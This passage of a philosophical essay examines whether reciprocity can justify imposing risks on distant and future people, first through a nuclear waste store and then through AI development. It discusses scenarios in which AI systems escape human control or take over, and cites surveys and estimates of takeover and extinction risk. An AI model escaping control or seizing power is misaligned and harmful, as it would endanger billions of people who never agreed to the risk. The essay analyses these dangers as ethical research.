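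The third rule can use the same threshold. The matching benefit must then keep people above a decent level if the danger materialises, and their existence does not count as part of that benefit. But the threshold cannot protect people who are already well above it. Under the threshold alone, even stealing a rich man's car would not count as a harm. We can add the ordinary comparison back in for existing victims, but it is unavailable for most of the villagers. If the successors inherit 110 instead of 150 and can live well on either, they have no complaint under the threshold about the missing 40.

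### Extinction and compensation

The third rule forbids adding to a risk of extinction at any probability, because a fund, a seed bank or a library is useless if nobody is left to use it. Some will find this too strict, since refusing to run a project to deflect asteroids could leave people in greater danger even if the project had a tiny chance of causing the disaster it was meant to prevent. It seems better to compare the total risk with and without the project, so that nobody counts as adding to a risk that they reduce overall for the same people.

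The other rules also have difficulties with extinction. Expected value treats it as an empty basket, which misses the difference between a generation that inherits ruins and one that never exists. The result also depends on how far ahead one looks. If the chance of extinction stays at 1 percent per generation, humanity can expect another 99 generations. At 10 percent, it can expect 9. Raising the chance from 1 percent to 10 therefore reduces the expected number of future generations by 90, but a calculation that covers only the next basket leaves out almost all of that loss.

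Rules based on people's claims count even less of the loss from human extinction. People killed in the catastrophe have the strongest possible complaint, but those who would have been born afterwards have none, because on the usual view merely possible people have no right to exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an account that guarantees future people only a sufficient life may give no reason to prefer a future of flourishing people to one with no people at all.

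The encyclopedia reports two ways to supplement such an account. One is a duty not to destroy valuable inherited goods, or the practices that let people pursue projects that extend into the future. The living would owe this duty to their contemporaries and predecessors, although later people would benefit. It is close to descending reciprocity, so it also raises the question of whether anyone can owe the dead anything. The other is the philosopher Catriona McKinnon's argument that creating a means of extinction damages human security even if it never kills anyone, because it threatens the goods that people need for a worthwhile life. Her argument explains why a small or unrealised danger can wrong people, but not how much worse extinction is than a disaster with survivors.

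### Why reciprocity asks too little on climate

Karnein thinks that indirect reciprocity requires too little even where there would be people to compensate. It connects each generation with the next, but greenhouse gas emissions may do more harm to people three or more generations away than to anyone sooner. Doing nothing might even benefit the next generation, which would escape the cost of cutting emissions. A generation could therefore satisfy the maxim by leaving its children a larger basket and still harm its great-grandchildren.

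A defender might say that the larger basket is worth less if it contains an unstable climate. That is fair, and it is why a basket's expected value should include what will happen to it later. But the reply works only if the living already care about those later effects, and A's gift to B does not give B a reason to value the interests of people in the year 300.

Karnein does not think human rights close the gap completely. She imagines a well that somebody publicly poisoned a hundred years ago. If a person drinks from it today and dies because nobody put up a sign, or because her contemporaries hoard the clean water, her contemporaries bear the main responsibility. Earlier people violate her rights only if they knowingly make it impossible, or extremely difficult, for her and her contemporaries to prevent the harm.

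The example closely fits the waste store. The builders could mark the site, publish its location and leave later generations to keep people away. On Karnein's view, they might then have done no injustice to a villager whose government lost the records, although she adds that they still have strong moral reasons to avoid such risks. This seems too generous to the builders. If each of twelve generations has a 95 percent chance of maintaining the store, the builders can foresee that the chance of all twelve doing so is probably not much better than even. Since they know the warning may well disappear, they keep some of the responsibility even after passing it on.

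Her own proposal is a right to be free from undue influence. Under it, earlier people may shape later lives, as they always do, but must not dictate them. Leaving behind a badly damaged climate could violate this right if later people had to spend their working lives building defences and moving cities. She admits that the right is narrow and would not cover harms that are unpleasant but manageable. A single waste store would hardly violate it, though hundreds of decaying ones might.

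### Duties without a shared practice

Reglitz rejects many philosophers' assumption that people must share some practice before they can owe each other fair shares. Some of these philosophers tie justice to coercive laws, others to the fair background of joint undertakings or to contributions to a common project. He argues that none of these connects the living with distant generations in the right way.

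The builders' laws will not coerce the villagers, who can repeal them. The waste will remain and close off some of the villagers' options, but closing off options is not enough for coercion. If it were, marrying someone would coerce everybody else who might have wanted to marry that person. The problem is the condition in which the builders leave the world, which is hard to describe with a theory that applies only to the rules of shared practices.

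Joint projects have a similar gap. Heath's pension scheme may explain what workers owe the retired, but it doesn't determine how much pollution the scheme may impose on outsiders. Reglitz argues that setting such a limit requires already knowing what outsiders are entitled to. For example, the amount of carbon the atmosphere can safely absorb depends on physics, and that limit matters because people's well-being depends on it, not because they have contributed to anything.

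Reglitz's deeper objection is that reciprocity gives the wrong reason for protecting future people. Even if every future person happened to be useful to somebody alive today, so that reciprocity protected them all, their protection would depend on that accident. Reglitz thinks they have claims because they are people with interests and a capacity for well-being, and because the living knowingly help determine the world they will live in. He contrasts this with a meteorite, for which nobody would be to blame.

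This account easily handles several cases that are difficult for reciprocity. The first generation has duties even though it received nothing. So do the inventors of antibiotics, the inventors of reactors, and builders who cannot gain anything from a village across the border. The account also stops the ratchet, because the villagers' entitlements do not shrink when an earlier generation behaves badly.

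However, the argument assumes that future people are owed more than a minimally decent life, so someone who thinks that minimum is enough need not accept it. This disagreement matters less for grave dangers such as poisoned water, which would violate the minimum, because many of the philosophers Reglitz criticises already accept that every human being is entitled to it. The dispute is mainly about what people may do to successors who will still be reasonably well off.

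Reglitz also leaves open how much later people are owed, and says that nobody could specify the exact shares of all future generations. He cites Brian Barry's suggestion that the living should not narrow their successors' range of opportunities, and should create new ones if they close some off. This gives the villagers a claim that does not depend on what the builders inherited or can expect in return. But a 5 percent chance of a leak does not close off an opportunity the way burning the last of the oil does. To decide whether the builders may impose that chance, we still need a rule about risk. Of the four rules, the protected-benefit rule fits Barry's suggestion best. The builders would have to leave enough clean water, money and knowledge, where the leak could not reach them, for the villagers to live as well as they were entitled to live without the store.

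## Distant populations exposed to AI risk

Unlike the builders of the waste store, who cannot ask the people of the year 300 for anything, a company that develops powerful AI systems could make requests of nearly everyone it endangers, because most of them are alive now. If one of its systems helped somebody to make a dangerous virus, or escaped the company's control, the damage could spread to countries that had no part in building the system. The farmer on the flood plain might be among the victims. She can't impose a similar risk on the developer, and if she has no internet connection, she can't use the product either, so direct reciprocity offers her nothing. Indirect reciprocity might still include her if she gives to some people and others give to her in return.

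### Exchange among strangers

Sociologists call indirect reciprocity "generalized exchange". Sometimes the gifts form a closed circle. Suppose Omar, Paula and Quentin each want to give a kidney to a sick spouse, but none is a match for their own spouse. Omar gives a kidney to Paula's husband, Paula to Quentin's wife, and Quentin to Omar's wife. Other exchanges have no fixed circle. A driver who helps a stranger on an empty road can only hope that somebody will stop for her one day.

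Omar has good reason to take part. The hospital knows who has promised what to whom, so it can schedule the operations together and prevent Quentin from backing out once his own wife has a kidney. Omar's wife is very likely to benefit, and he could have refused the terms. The driver has much less assurance, since nobody records her good deed and she may never break down. But stopping takes only ten minutes, and she chose to do it, so she has little to complain about if nobody repays her.

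A chain of indirect reciprocity that exposes people to danger should work more like a kidney exchange than like strangers helping each other at the roadside. Suppose an AI developer in California imposes a risk on a farmer on another continent. She did not offer to bear the risk, and it could kill her. Her exposure is part of a fair exchange only if we can trace what she gives and receives, she has a real chance of receiving something, and she has some say over the terms. Reputation can help meet these conditions in a village, because people know who helps and who only takes. It helps much less between the developer and the farmer.

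### Whether reciprocity stops at the border

The political philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni argues that duties of equality hold only among people who belong to the same state. Maffettone (2014), in *Reciprocity, Equality and International Justice*, explains that Sangiovanni bases these duties on reciprocity in providing basic public goods. For example, a nurse and an accountant in the same country help pay for the courts, police and roads that both need to earn a living. Each can therefore ask for a fair share of what this arrangement makes possible. On Sangiovanni's view, states do not jointly provide such goods, so the nurse has no similar claim against an accountant abroad. He accepts that justice requires something across borders, but less than among fellow citizens.

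This matters for risk because Hansson's criterion requires a fair share of the advantages. If "fair" means roughly equal only among fellow citizens, the developer's compatriots could claim much more of AI's benefits than the farmer could, even if they all face the same danger.

Heaney (2016), in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, assumes that Sangiovanni is right about which conditions create duties of equality but rejects his factual claims about where those conditions hold. Maffettone also finds these claims problematic. The AI industry illustrates why someone might doubt them. An AI developer depends on foreign chip factories and mines, undersea cables, and patent and trade rules that many states uphold. The people who maintain all this contribute to the developer's business in much the same way as the taxpayers who fund its local courts.

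But this reply does more for a miner than for the farmer. She sells maize in a local market, and no chip factory depends on her. If duties of equality arise from cooperation, extending them from the state to the world economy still leaves out the people with the smallest part in that economy. Tan's *The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries* describes a more general strategy of showing that the reasons for caring about inequality between fellow citizens apply to everyone in the world. That would include the farmer, but only if the reasons don't depend on what each person has contributed.

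Sangiovanni's view is also about equality, not danger. Someone can deny that a baker in France owes a baker in Peru an equal income and still think it would be wrong for him to poison her. So even if Sangiovanni is right, the farmer loses at most a claim to an equal share, and she can still object to a risk that brings her no advantage.

### People who cannot contribute

Gosseries's example of a person born with multiple disabilities raises a similar difficulty within a single country. Gosseries thinks many people would deny that anyone's contribution explains why we owe her care, or that her own contribution determines how much we owe her.

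His example concerns care, but the same point applies to protection from risk. Suppose a chemical plant has two neighbours. One works at the plant, and the other has severe disabilities and has never been able to work. The plant could save money by moving a chimney closer to the second neighbour's house, which would raise her yearly chance of a fatal lung disease from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Hardly anyone would say she has a weaker claim to clean air because she produces less. If anything, she may need more protection, because moving away would be harder for her.

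A defender of reciprocity can point out that it requires a return only from people able to make one, a condition Gosseries includes in his general statement of the idea. This condition excuses the second neighbour from contributing, but it does not explain why the plant must protect her. The obvious explanation is that a lung disease would be as bad for her as for anyone else, and the same is true of the farmer.

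Other people's decisions are also part of why the farmer can't contribute to AI. She might contribute a good deal if someone built a power line to her village and sold her a cheap phone. It would be strange if a developer owed her less because she lacked infrastructure that richer people could have provided.

Perhaps people's contributions to a practice should affect how they divide its profits, but not how much danger others may expose them to. An engineer who spent ten years on an AI system could then earn more from it than the farmer does, without being entitled to any more safety. This seems the most reasonable role for reciprocity, but it means the farmer's protection has to come from some other principle.

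### Who uses AI and who is offline

About 2 billion people do not use the internet, while 6.3 billion, or 76 percent of the world's population, do, according to the United Nations agency for digital technologies (ITU 2026). The share of people online is 93 percent in high-income countries and 32 percent in low-income ones. At most about one in eight of those offline lack network coverage, since 97 percent of people live within reach of at least a 3G network. Cost is a larger obstacle. A basic mobile data plan costs 6.1 percent of average income in the typical least developed country, against 1.2 percent in the typical country worldwide. Only 57 percent of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone.

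Far fewer people use AI than use the internet. Microsoft uses data from its own software, adjusted for differences between countries, to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. The 2025 figures below come from Microsoft (2026), and those for early 2026 come from a later Microsoft report (2026). The most recent figures appeared in September in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

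| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft emphasises, but use has grown almost as fast proportionally in the South as in the North. About five in six working-age people in the South did not use generative AI in the spring of 2026. In the United States, 67 percent didn't use it either, so a lack of access can't be the only reason.

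These figures are rough. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) states that the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. The measure also counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who relies on it all day.

An internet connection might not be enough for the farmer to use AI. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, based on earlier data, estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, about twice as many as are offline. It also finds that, even after adjusting for income and internet access, AI use is lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text.

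People can also benefit from AI without using it. The farmer might get a better diagnosis because a nurse at her clinic uses AI, or buy a cheaper drug that researchers found with it. But the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* points out that weak electricity supplies, skills and institutions limit how far countries can turn access to AI into better public services. It recommends that developing countries adapt affordable "small AI", built for particular tasks and local languages, instead of building the most advanced models themselves.

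If the World Bank is right, much of what the farmer could gain may not depend on the most dangerous systems. A small program that recognises diseases in maize could help her a great deal without being able to help anyone make a virus. Its benefits would not count in favour of exposing her to the risks of much more powerful systems, just as Ben could not justify his drums of fuel if his pump would run on something safer. A developer might answer that companies often train small models on the output of large ones. Where that is true, it is a fair reply, but it supports building only the large models that the small ones need, and perhaps not the next, more dangerous generation.

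### What distant people supply

Distant people also contribute to AI, because companies train their systems on text, pictures and recordings from all over the world. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes how developers collect much of this material from websites without telling the people it concerns. Its examples include Clearview AI, which gathered billions of photographs from social media and other sites to build a facial recognition tool that police forces used.

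Other people already face dangers from AI because they supply labour and materials for it. Workers in poorer countries label images and text used to train AI systems, and miners dig up metals used in computers. Jonker (2020), in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, notes that mining minerals and building smartphone components exposes people in developing economies to a greater risk of industrial accidents. He also mentions that moderating online content may harm workers' mental health.

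We can now compare an employee of an AI developer in California, a translator in Manila who pays the developer 20 dollars a month, and the farmer. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying within ten years in a pandemic that somebody creates with the developer's system.

| | Employee | Paying user abroad | Farmer with no access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
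| Benefit | A high salary, company shares and use of the product | Several hours of work saved each week | Nothing directly, though she may later get better medicine |
| Contribution | Designs and tests the system | Fees, and data from her use of the product | Little or nothing, perhaps a recording of her language |
| Influence | Can object inside the company, resign or warn the public, and can vote for the government that regulates it | Can cancel her subscription and lobby her own government | Can vote, but for a government with no authority over the developer |

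The first row is probably too even. The farmer lives far from cities and hospitals, so she might be less likely to catch an infection but also less likely to survive it. She is also less exposed to some other dangers of AI, such as online fraud or losing an office job.

The employee might say that she would never impose a risk on the farmer that she does not bear herself. Her bearing it is some evidence that she believes the risk is worth taking, but that is partly because she earns a salary. Like the child downstream from the two workshops, the farmer bears an equal risk and gets nothing for it. Hansson's condition on influence would also give the farmer as much say over the danger as the employee has, since they are equally exposed to it.

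### Whether past contributions create a claim

Someone whose writing or photographs helped train an AI system might say its developer owes her something in return. Her claim avoids the toffee apple objection, because developers sought out the data and took it expecting to profit. If taking the benefit of other people's work and giving nothing back is ever free-riding, this seems to be a clear case.

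But the claim may be very small. Suppose a developer has trained a system on 10 trillion words and sets aside 10 billion dollars to pay the people who wrote them, or a tenth of a cent per word. A blogger who has published two million words would get 2,000 dollars, and someone who has written 2,000 words on a forum would get 2 dollars. The farmer would get nothing, or 5 dollars if a radio station once put a 5,000-word interview with her online. Her words might deserve a higher price because there is so little text in her language. Even so, paying people for their data would mostly reward those who were already online.

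Workers who label data or mine metals have made larger contributions, and their wages may not have settled the debt, although their employers might say otherwise. Jonker argues that a company that can easily move its factory has much more bargaining power than its workers, so they may pretend to mind danger less than they do to get the job. Even a generous wage for labelling pictures pays the worker only for that work, not for a risk that she would bear anyway, along with everyone who never worked for the company.

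Contributing to a system is also different from agreeing to its risks. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that even people who knowingly let a company use their data can't meaningfully consent to everything a system might later do with it. For example, an actor might record her voice for audiobooks, and a system trained on the recordings could use her voice to give financial advice or spread hatred. She can't easily withdraw her consent either, because removing the influence of her recordings may require the company to retrain the whole system. If her consent to the use of her data doesn't cover even a fake recording of her own voice, it can hardly cover a risk to her life.

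A past contribution can therefore support a claim to some of the profits, but it does not justify the danger. It may even strengthen the actor's complaint, because imposing a new risk on someone who gave the developer something useful is close to the opposite of reciprocity.

### Whether later benefits could make earlier exposure fair

The developer might reply that the farmer's benefits are still to come. Suppose its systems will help researchers find a malaria drug that would lower her chance of an early death by 3 in 1,000. If the drug were certain to reach her, this benefit would outweigh the 1 in 1,000 risk. If it had a one in three chance of reaching her, the benefit and the risk would be equal, and at any lower chance she would be worse off. If new drugs reached people in low-income countries no more often than the internet does, the chance would be 32 percent, leaving her slightly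 worse off. The comparison is crude, since drugs don't depend on phone networks, but it shows that the fairness of the risk can depend on roads and clinics as much as on the technology.

Even if the odds favour her, the drug may come too late. If the pandemic kills her in the fifth year and the drug arrives in the eighth, she bears the risk without getting the benefit. Jonker suggests testing a risky decision by imagining having to defend it to the person it harmed. He compares two ways of getting through somebody's door to save a third person from choking: kicking it down, or blowing it open with explosives, which is easier but has a small chance of burning down the house. The two may be equally good on average, but an owner whose house had burned down would not accept that as sufficient justification. The farmer's children could make the same objection, much as Jeb could object to his 50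 cents.

It also matters when the developer takes on the duty to provide the benefit. Suppose a man secretly stores fireworks in the cellar of a block of flats for a year. Nothing explodes, and he then gives each of the other residents a share of his profits. They had no right to the money while the fireworks were there, and he could have kept it. His gift makes some amends, but it does not make the storage fair. The storage would have been much easier to justify if he had told the residents at the start, moved the fireworks to a fireproof room and signed a contract to share the profits.

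Before building the systems that create the risk, a developer could do something similar by giving poor countries' health ministries the right to make any drug its systems discover. The farmer's chance of receiving the drug would then depend less on the developer's later generosity. The promise would still have to offer her more than others already owe her, and it would have to give her a fair share. If the drug left her only slightly safer while the employee became rich, she would be in much the same position as the lower class in Hansson's example.

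### A say in risky decisions

Unlike the people of the year 300, the farmer could help decide whether the terms are good enough. Under Jonker's "Participation Principle", people have a claim to take part in a decision to the extent that it puts them at risk, as long as their participation is practicable and makes the decision properly responsive to their attitudes to risk. He has in mind cases of what he calls "choice displacement", such as a factory owner deciding whether to build one emergency exit or two. The owner controls the decision, but it matters far more to the workers, who might die in a fire.

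Attitudes to risk matter because reasonable people differ in how much risk they will accept. In another of Jonker's examples, a society must divide 100 gold coins among 50 people. It could give each person two coins, or it could give two coins to half of them and a lottery ticket to each of the others, with an even chance of winning eight coins or owing four. A ticket is worth two coins on average, but a cautious person could reasonably refuse it, and nobody seems entitled to accept it for her.

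The developer could survey the farmer, but Jonker doubts that this would be reliable. Poor communities that compete for investment have a reason to seem less worried than they are. People's attitudes also vary from one kind of risk to another, and a large change such as moving from a farm to a factory may alter them. Letting people take part in the decision avoids some of these problems, although Jonker admits that the pressure to seem unworried may affect participation too.

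Where participation is impossible or unreliable, Jonker falls back on his "Vulnerability Veto", which says that if other things are equal, decision makers must choose the option that puts vulnerable people at less risk. Suppose one plan for developing AI would be worth 10 units to the farmer for certain. Another has a 90 percent chance of giving her 20 units and a 10 percent chance of taking 80 from her, which also averages 10. The rule requires the first plan. But if the second plan could give her 25 units instead of 20, its average would rise to 14.5, and the rule would no longer exclude it.

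The name "veto" is therefore a little misleading, since the rule mainly settles ties. This makes it a weak protection against AI risk in particular, because developers often expect enormous benefits from their systems, and anyone who expects large enough benefits can claim that the dangerous plan is better on average. The protected-benefit rule is stricter because it depends on what the farmer would have left if the danger materialised.

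Participation would do more for the farmer, but eight billion people can't all take part directly. In practice her government would have to speak for her, perhaps in negotiations over a treaty on the most powerful systems. It might do this badly, because a minister who hopes the developer will build a data centre in the capital has a reason to play down the danger to a distant village. The farmer would also find it hard to hold the minister to account for a risk she has never heard of, so somebody would first have to explain it to her in her own language, over the radio or in person.

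A vote would not guarantee fair terms either. If everyone in the world voted on the developer's plans, and AI users were more willing to accept the danger, they might one day outvote everyone else. The farmer would then still bear a risk that brought her nothing, even though she had voted. Participation is probably most useful to her before any such vote, when her government and others like it can refuse their support until the developer commits to benefits that will reach her.

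## Future generations and AI risk

Like the people of the year 300, someone born twenty years after a company builds a dangerous AI system has no say in that decision. But most of the danger from the waste store comes after its builders have died, whereas the worst dangers from AI might come within a few years and threaten the developers and everyone else alive, as well as people born later. AI developers therefore have a reason for caution that the reactors' builders lacked. They also have more to gain, because successful AI might greatly lengthen their own lives.

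The best argument that reciprocity permits the risk to later people goes roughly as follows:

1. Earlier generations took risks with new technologies, such as steam engines, vaccines and nuclear power, and did not ask us first.
2. We are far better off because they did.
3. We should therefore do for our successors what earlier people did for us.
4. Advanced AI could benefit our successors even more than earlier inventions benefited us.
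5. We may therefore expose them to its risks, as earlier people exposed us to theirs.

Someone who enjoys antibiotics and electricity but opposes every new technology seems to benefit from other people's boldness without showing any of her own, which gives the argument much of its appeal. Step 3 already requires more than Gosseries's substantive maxim, under which a generation need not match its predecessors' progress. Step 5 is harder to defend because it depends on the old and new risks being alike.

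### What earlier generations risked

Suppose a thousand factories each install an early steam boiler with a 1 percent chance of exploding. About ten explode and kill people, but engineers can study the wreckage while the other 990 factories keep running. Later generations get safer boilers as well as the goods the factories produce. An AI system with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone has the same chance of failing as any one boiler, but nobody would survive to learn from its failure.

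Some people see more continuity between old and new dangers. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) holds that AI both adds a new category of risk and changes the speed, scale and interaction of existing ones. An epidemic started with AI's help would be a worse version of a danger we inherited, and societies have some experience of epidemics. This continuity helps step 5 only a little, because speed and scale largely determine whether a society can recover. Losing control to AI systems also has no close counterpart among the risks earlier people took.

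The first nuclear test is a precedent for risking everything. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström recalls that physicists preparing the test could not fully exclude a chain reaction that would ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the risk and found ignition very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945, before the people in charge knew, as we do now, that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

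The precedent gives step 5 little support. If the physicists were wrong to go ahead, we cannot justify our own gamble by pointing to theirs, even if we later gained from nuclear power. If they were right, it was partly because they had good reason to think the danger remote, but many people who work on AI don't think its dangers are remote.

### An invention with no inherited counterpart

The inventors of a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human, would not have inherited it from an earlier generation, so the descending model gives them no duty to pass it on. This weakens step 3, but it also helps the developers justify the risk. Benefits can count in favour of a risk only if the people exposed were not already owed them, and later people are not owed the products of a machine that nobody has yet invented.

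Most of what AI endangers is inherited. Earlier people left us working institutions, a habitable planet and the ability to run our own affairs. If we have a duty to pass these on to our successors, that duty includes not losing them through an invention, however new it is.

Step 3 counts only the risks that earlier people took, but they also showed restraint. In 1972, for example, governments agreed to give up biological weapons, though not all of them kept their word. At least on the free-rider reading, people who have benefited from restraint over one dangerous technology have some reason to show restraint over another. This applies to AI even though no earlier generation held back from building it for our sake, since none could have built it.

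AI is also less new than the argument so far assumes, since companies train their systems on text and pictures that people have produced over centuries. Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* that access to AI should therefore be a legal right. They point out that patents and copyrights expire and that public libraries lend books to people who could not buy them, and argue that private companies similarly should not monopolise systems built on public knowledge.

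The right they propose would give people fair access to AI today, when access is very unequal, and limit AI's energy use so that later generations can still live well. To show the scale of possible demand, they imagine 1.47 billion phones each sending 60 requests a second to AI systems, or about 88 billion requests a second. This assumes every phone sends requests at its peak rate at the same moment, so the figure is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast. They would have governments measure AI's energy use, set thresholds for it and adopt rules for sharing out what AI systems produce.

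This resembles descending reciprocity, since companies that received knowledge from earlier people would have to pass on what they made with it. But training an AI system on a book does not use up the book. Later people can still read it, so a company that keeps its system to itself has not reduced the inheritance it received. The free-rider reading supports the proposal better, as it did the blogger's claim to a share of the profits.

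The right is incomplete as a limit on risk. A cap on energy use would not stop an AI system from escaping human control, and wide access to a dangerous system could make misuse more likely. Guaranteed access might still be part of the fair share of benefits that Hansson requires for people exposed to a risk, but a legal right to use AI would be worthless if an AI system took over.

### Häggström's taxi

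Häggström asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a drawbridge begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. He compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the AI model GPT-5.

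Häggström names three differences between the cases. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model. Eight billion lives are in danger instead of four, although the benefits are larger too. And the driver at least asks his passengers. He thinks all three differences are reasons for Altman to be even more cautious than the driver.

The second difference supports his position less clearly. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1 percent chance of death reduces life expectancy by about five months. Saving five minutes is not worth that, but a cure for cancer might be. The taxi example shows only that a small convenience cannot justify a 1 percent chance of death, and it leaves open what a large benefit could justify. No catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025, but that does not show the risk was negligible, because even a release with a 2 percent risk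 would go well 98 times out of 100.

Since no activity is entirely safe, Häggström asks what probability of extinction would be acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this number a person's "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2 percent, reasoning that many other things could wipe out humanity and AI might save us from them. Häggström does not give his own number, saying only that it is far below the current risk, which he judged in 2025 to be well into double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

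Even a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He gives this great weight but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms. Hansson's approach gives a different result. From each person's position, a one in a million risk is a tenth of the risk that the dyer and the metalworker impose on each other every year, and people could reasonably accept it for a fair share of a large benefit.

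Neither calculation includes people who are not yet alive. Counting 10 quadrillion possible future people, as in Greaves's example, would raise the expected deaths to 10 billion, though most of these would be people who never existed rather than people who died. Häggström now considers this an impractical detour, since the danger to people already alive is reason enough to act. That may be good advice for a campaigner, but it does not help us decide what we owe later people.

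Like Hansson, Häggström rejects giving every person a veto, so he does not think the medical idea of informed consent fits. He asks instead for democratic consent from well-informed voters, in elections where AI risk is a central issue. In *Full speed ahead!*, he goes further and suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

Such a vote would be a great improvement for people like the farmer. It would do less for people born later, because a majority of the living could vote for a gamble that favours the living. Their agreement would show that they were willing to bear the risk themselves, but not that the terms were fair to anyone else.

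### How accepted risks add up

Häggström warns against applying a Faust parameter to one release at a time. If a 2 percent risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new model from every other company. The chance of catastrophe would then be 18 percent after ten releases and 51 percent after 35, though each company could say it had taken only a small risk. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, makes the related point that discussions of risk management often look at companies one by one, although society accepts the risk from all of them together.

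The calculation assumes that each release carries a separate risk. If the danger instead depends on a single unknown fact, such as whether a widely used safety method works, 35 releases together might carry little more risk than the first. But newer models are usually more capable, so the risk per release could also rise. The 51 percent figure illustrates how quickly a tolerable risk can become intolerable, but it is not a forecast.

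One solution is to treat the Faust parameter as a limit on the combined risk of all releases. To keep the total at 2 percent over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700. This limit also raises a question of fairness between generations, because if 2 percent is all the risk humanity should ever accept, a generation that uses all of it leaves later generations no room for dangerous inventions of their own.

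The same problem could arise in practice under a proposed law. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that governments might require each company to keep the existential risk it creates below 1 percent per month. A company at this limit would create a risk of about 11 percent over a year. Five such companies would together create a risk of about 45 percent over a year and more than 50 percent by the end of the fourteenth month. The limit would still be far stricter than no limit, and companies might stay well below it.

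Developing AI more slowly doesn't always reduce the total risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, from step hazard, the danger of moving to a more capable one. State hazard grows with every month that people use the model. Step hazard depends on how far capabilities advance, not on how fast. Spreading the same advances over twice as long therefore leaves step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard, unless people use the extra time to make the models safer.

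### Current estimates

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 272 experts surveyed in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts estimated that, if companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks, 18 of 24 kinds of risk would each have a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5 percent, for dangerous capabilities such as skill at deception or weapons design. For AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, the experts estimated that affordable precautions would lower the chance by 8 percentage points, to 9 percent.

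These figures are of little use for estimating the risk of extinction, because the survey counted more than a million deaths, or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, as a catastrophe. A million deaths would be a terrible loss, but about that many people die every six days from all causes. Saeri and colleagues also warn against adding up the 18 risks, because they did not ask for a joint probability and the catastrophes may well be correlated. The survey shows a lack of reciprocity among people alive today. The experts judged users and the general public most vulnerable, and gave AI developers and governments most of the responsibility for preventing harm.

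Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board and helped develop a widely used way of training AI models on human ratings, is more alarmed about the near future. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). A few days later, he said in an interview that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within that year if developers do not slow down. He wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms immediately (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

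Other estimates vary widely. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates a 25 percent chance of extinction within a few decades, while experts estimate the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. Part of the variation comes from different dates and definitions, but much of it is real disagreement. Someone with a Faust parameter of 2 percent would accept the lowest of these risks and reject the highest.

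Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI's threat to human survival. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay may have irreversible results. The duty does not depend on what anyone has received or can return, so it avoids the main weakness of reciprocity. However, holding AI back may also have irreversible results if people die whom AI could have saved.

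### The cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, and that AI might cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would give them 1,400 by keeping their death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

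(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

This is a break-even point for life expectancy, not a level of risk that Bostrom recommends. He also considers people who dislike gambling with their lives, and safety research that makes waiting worthwhile. In many of his models, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less careful developers or leaving people exposed to existing AI systems for longer.

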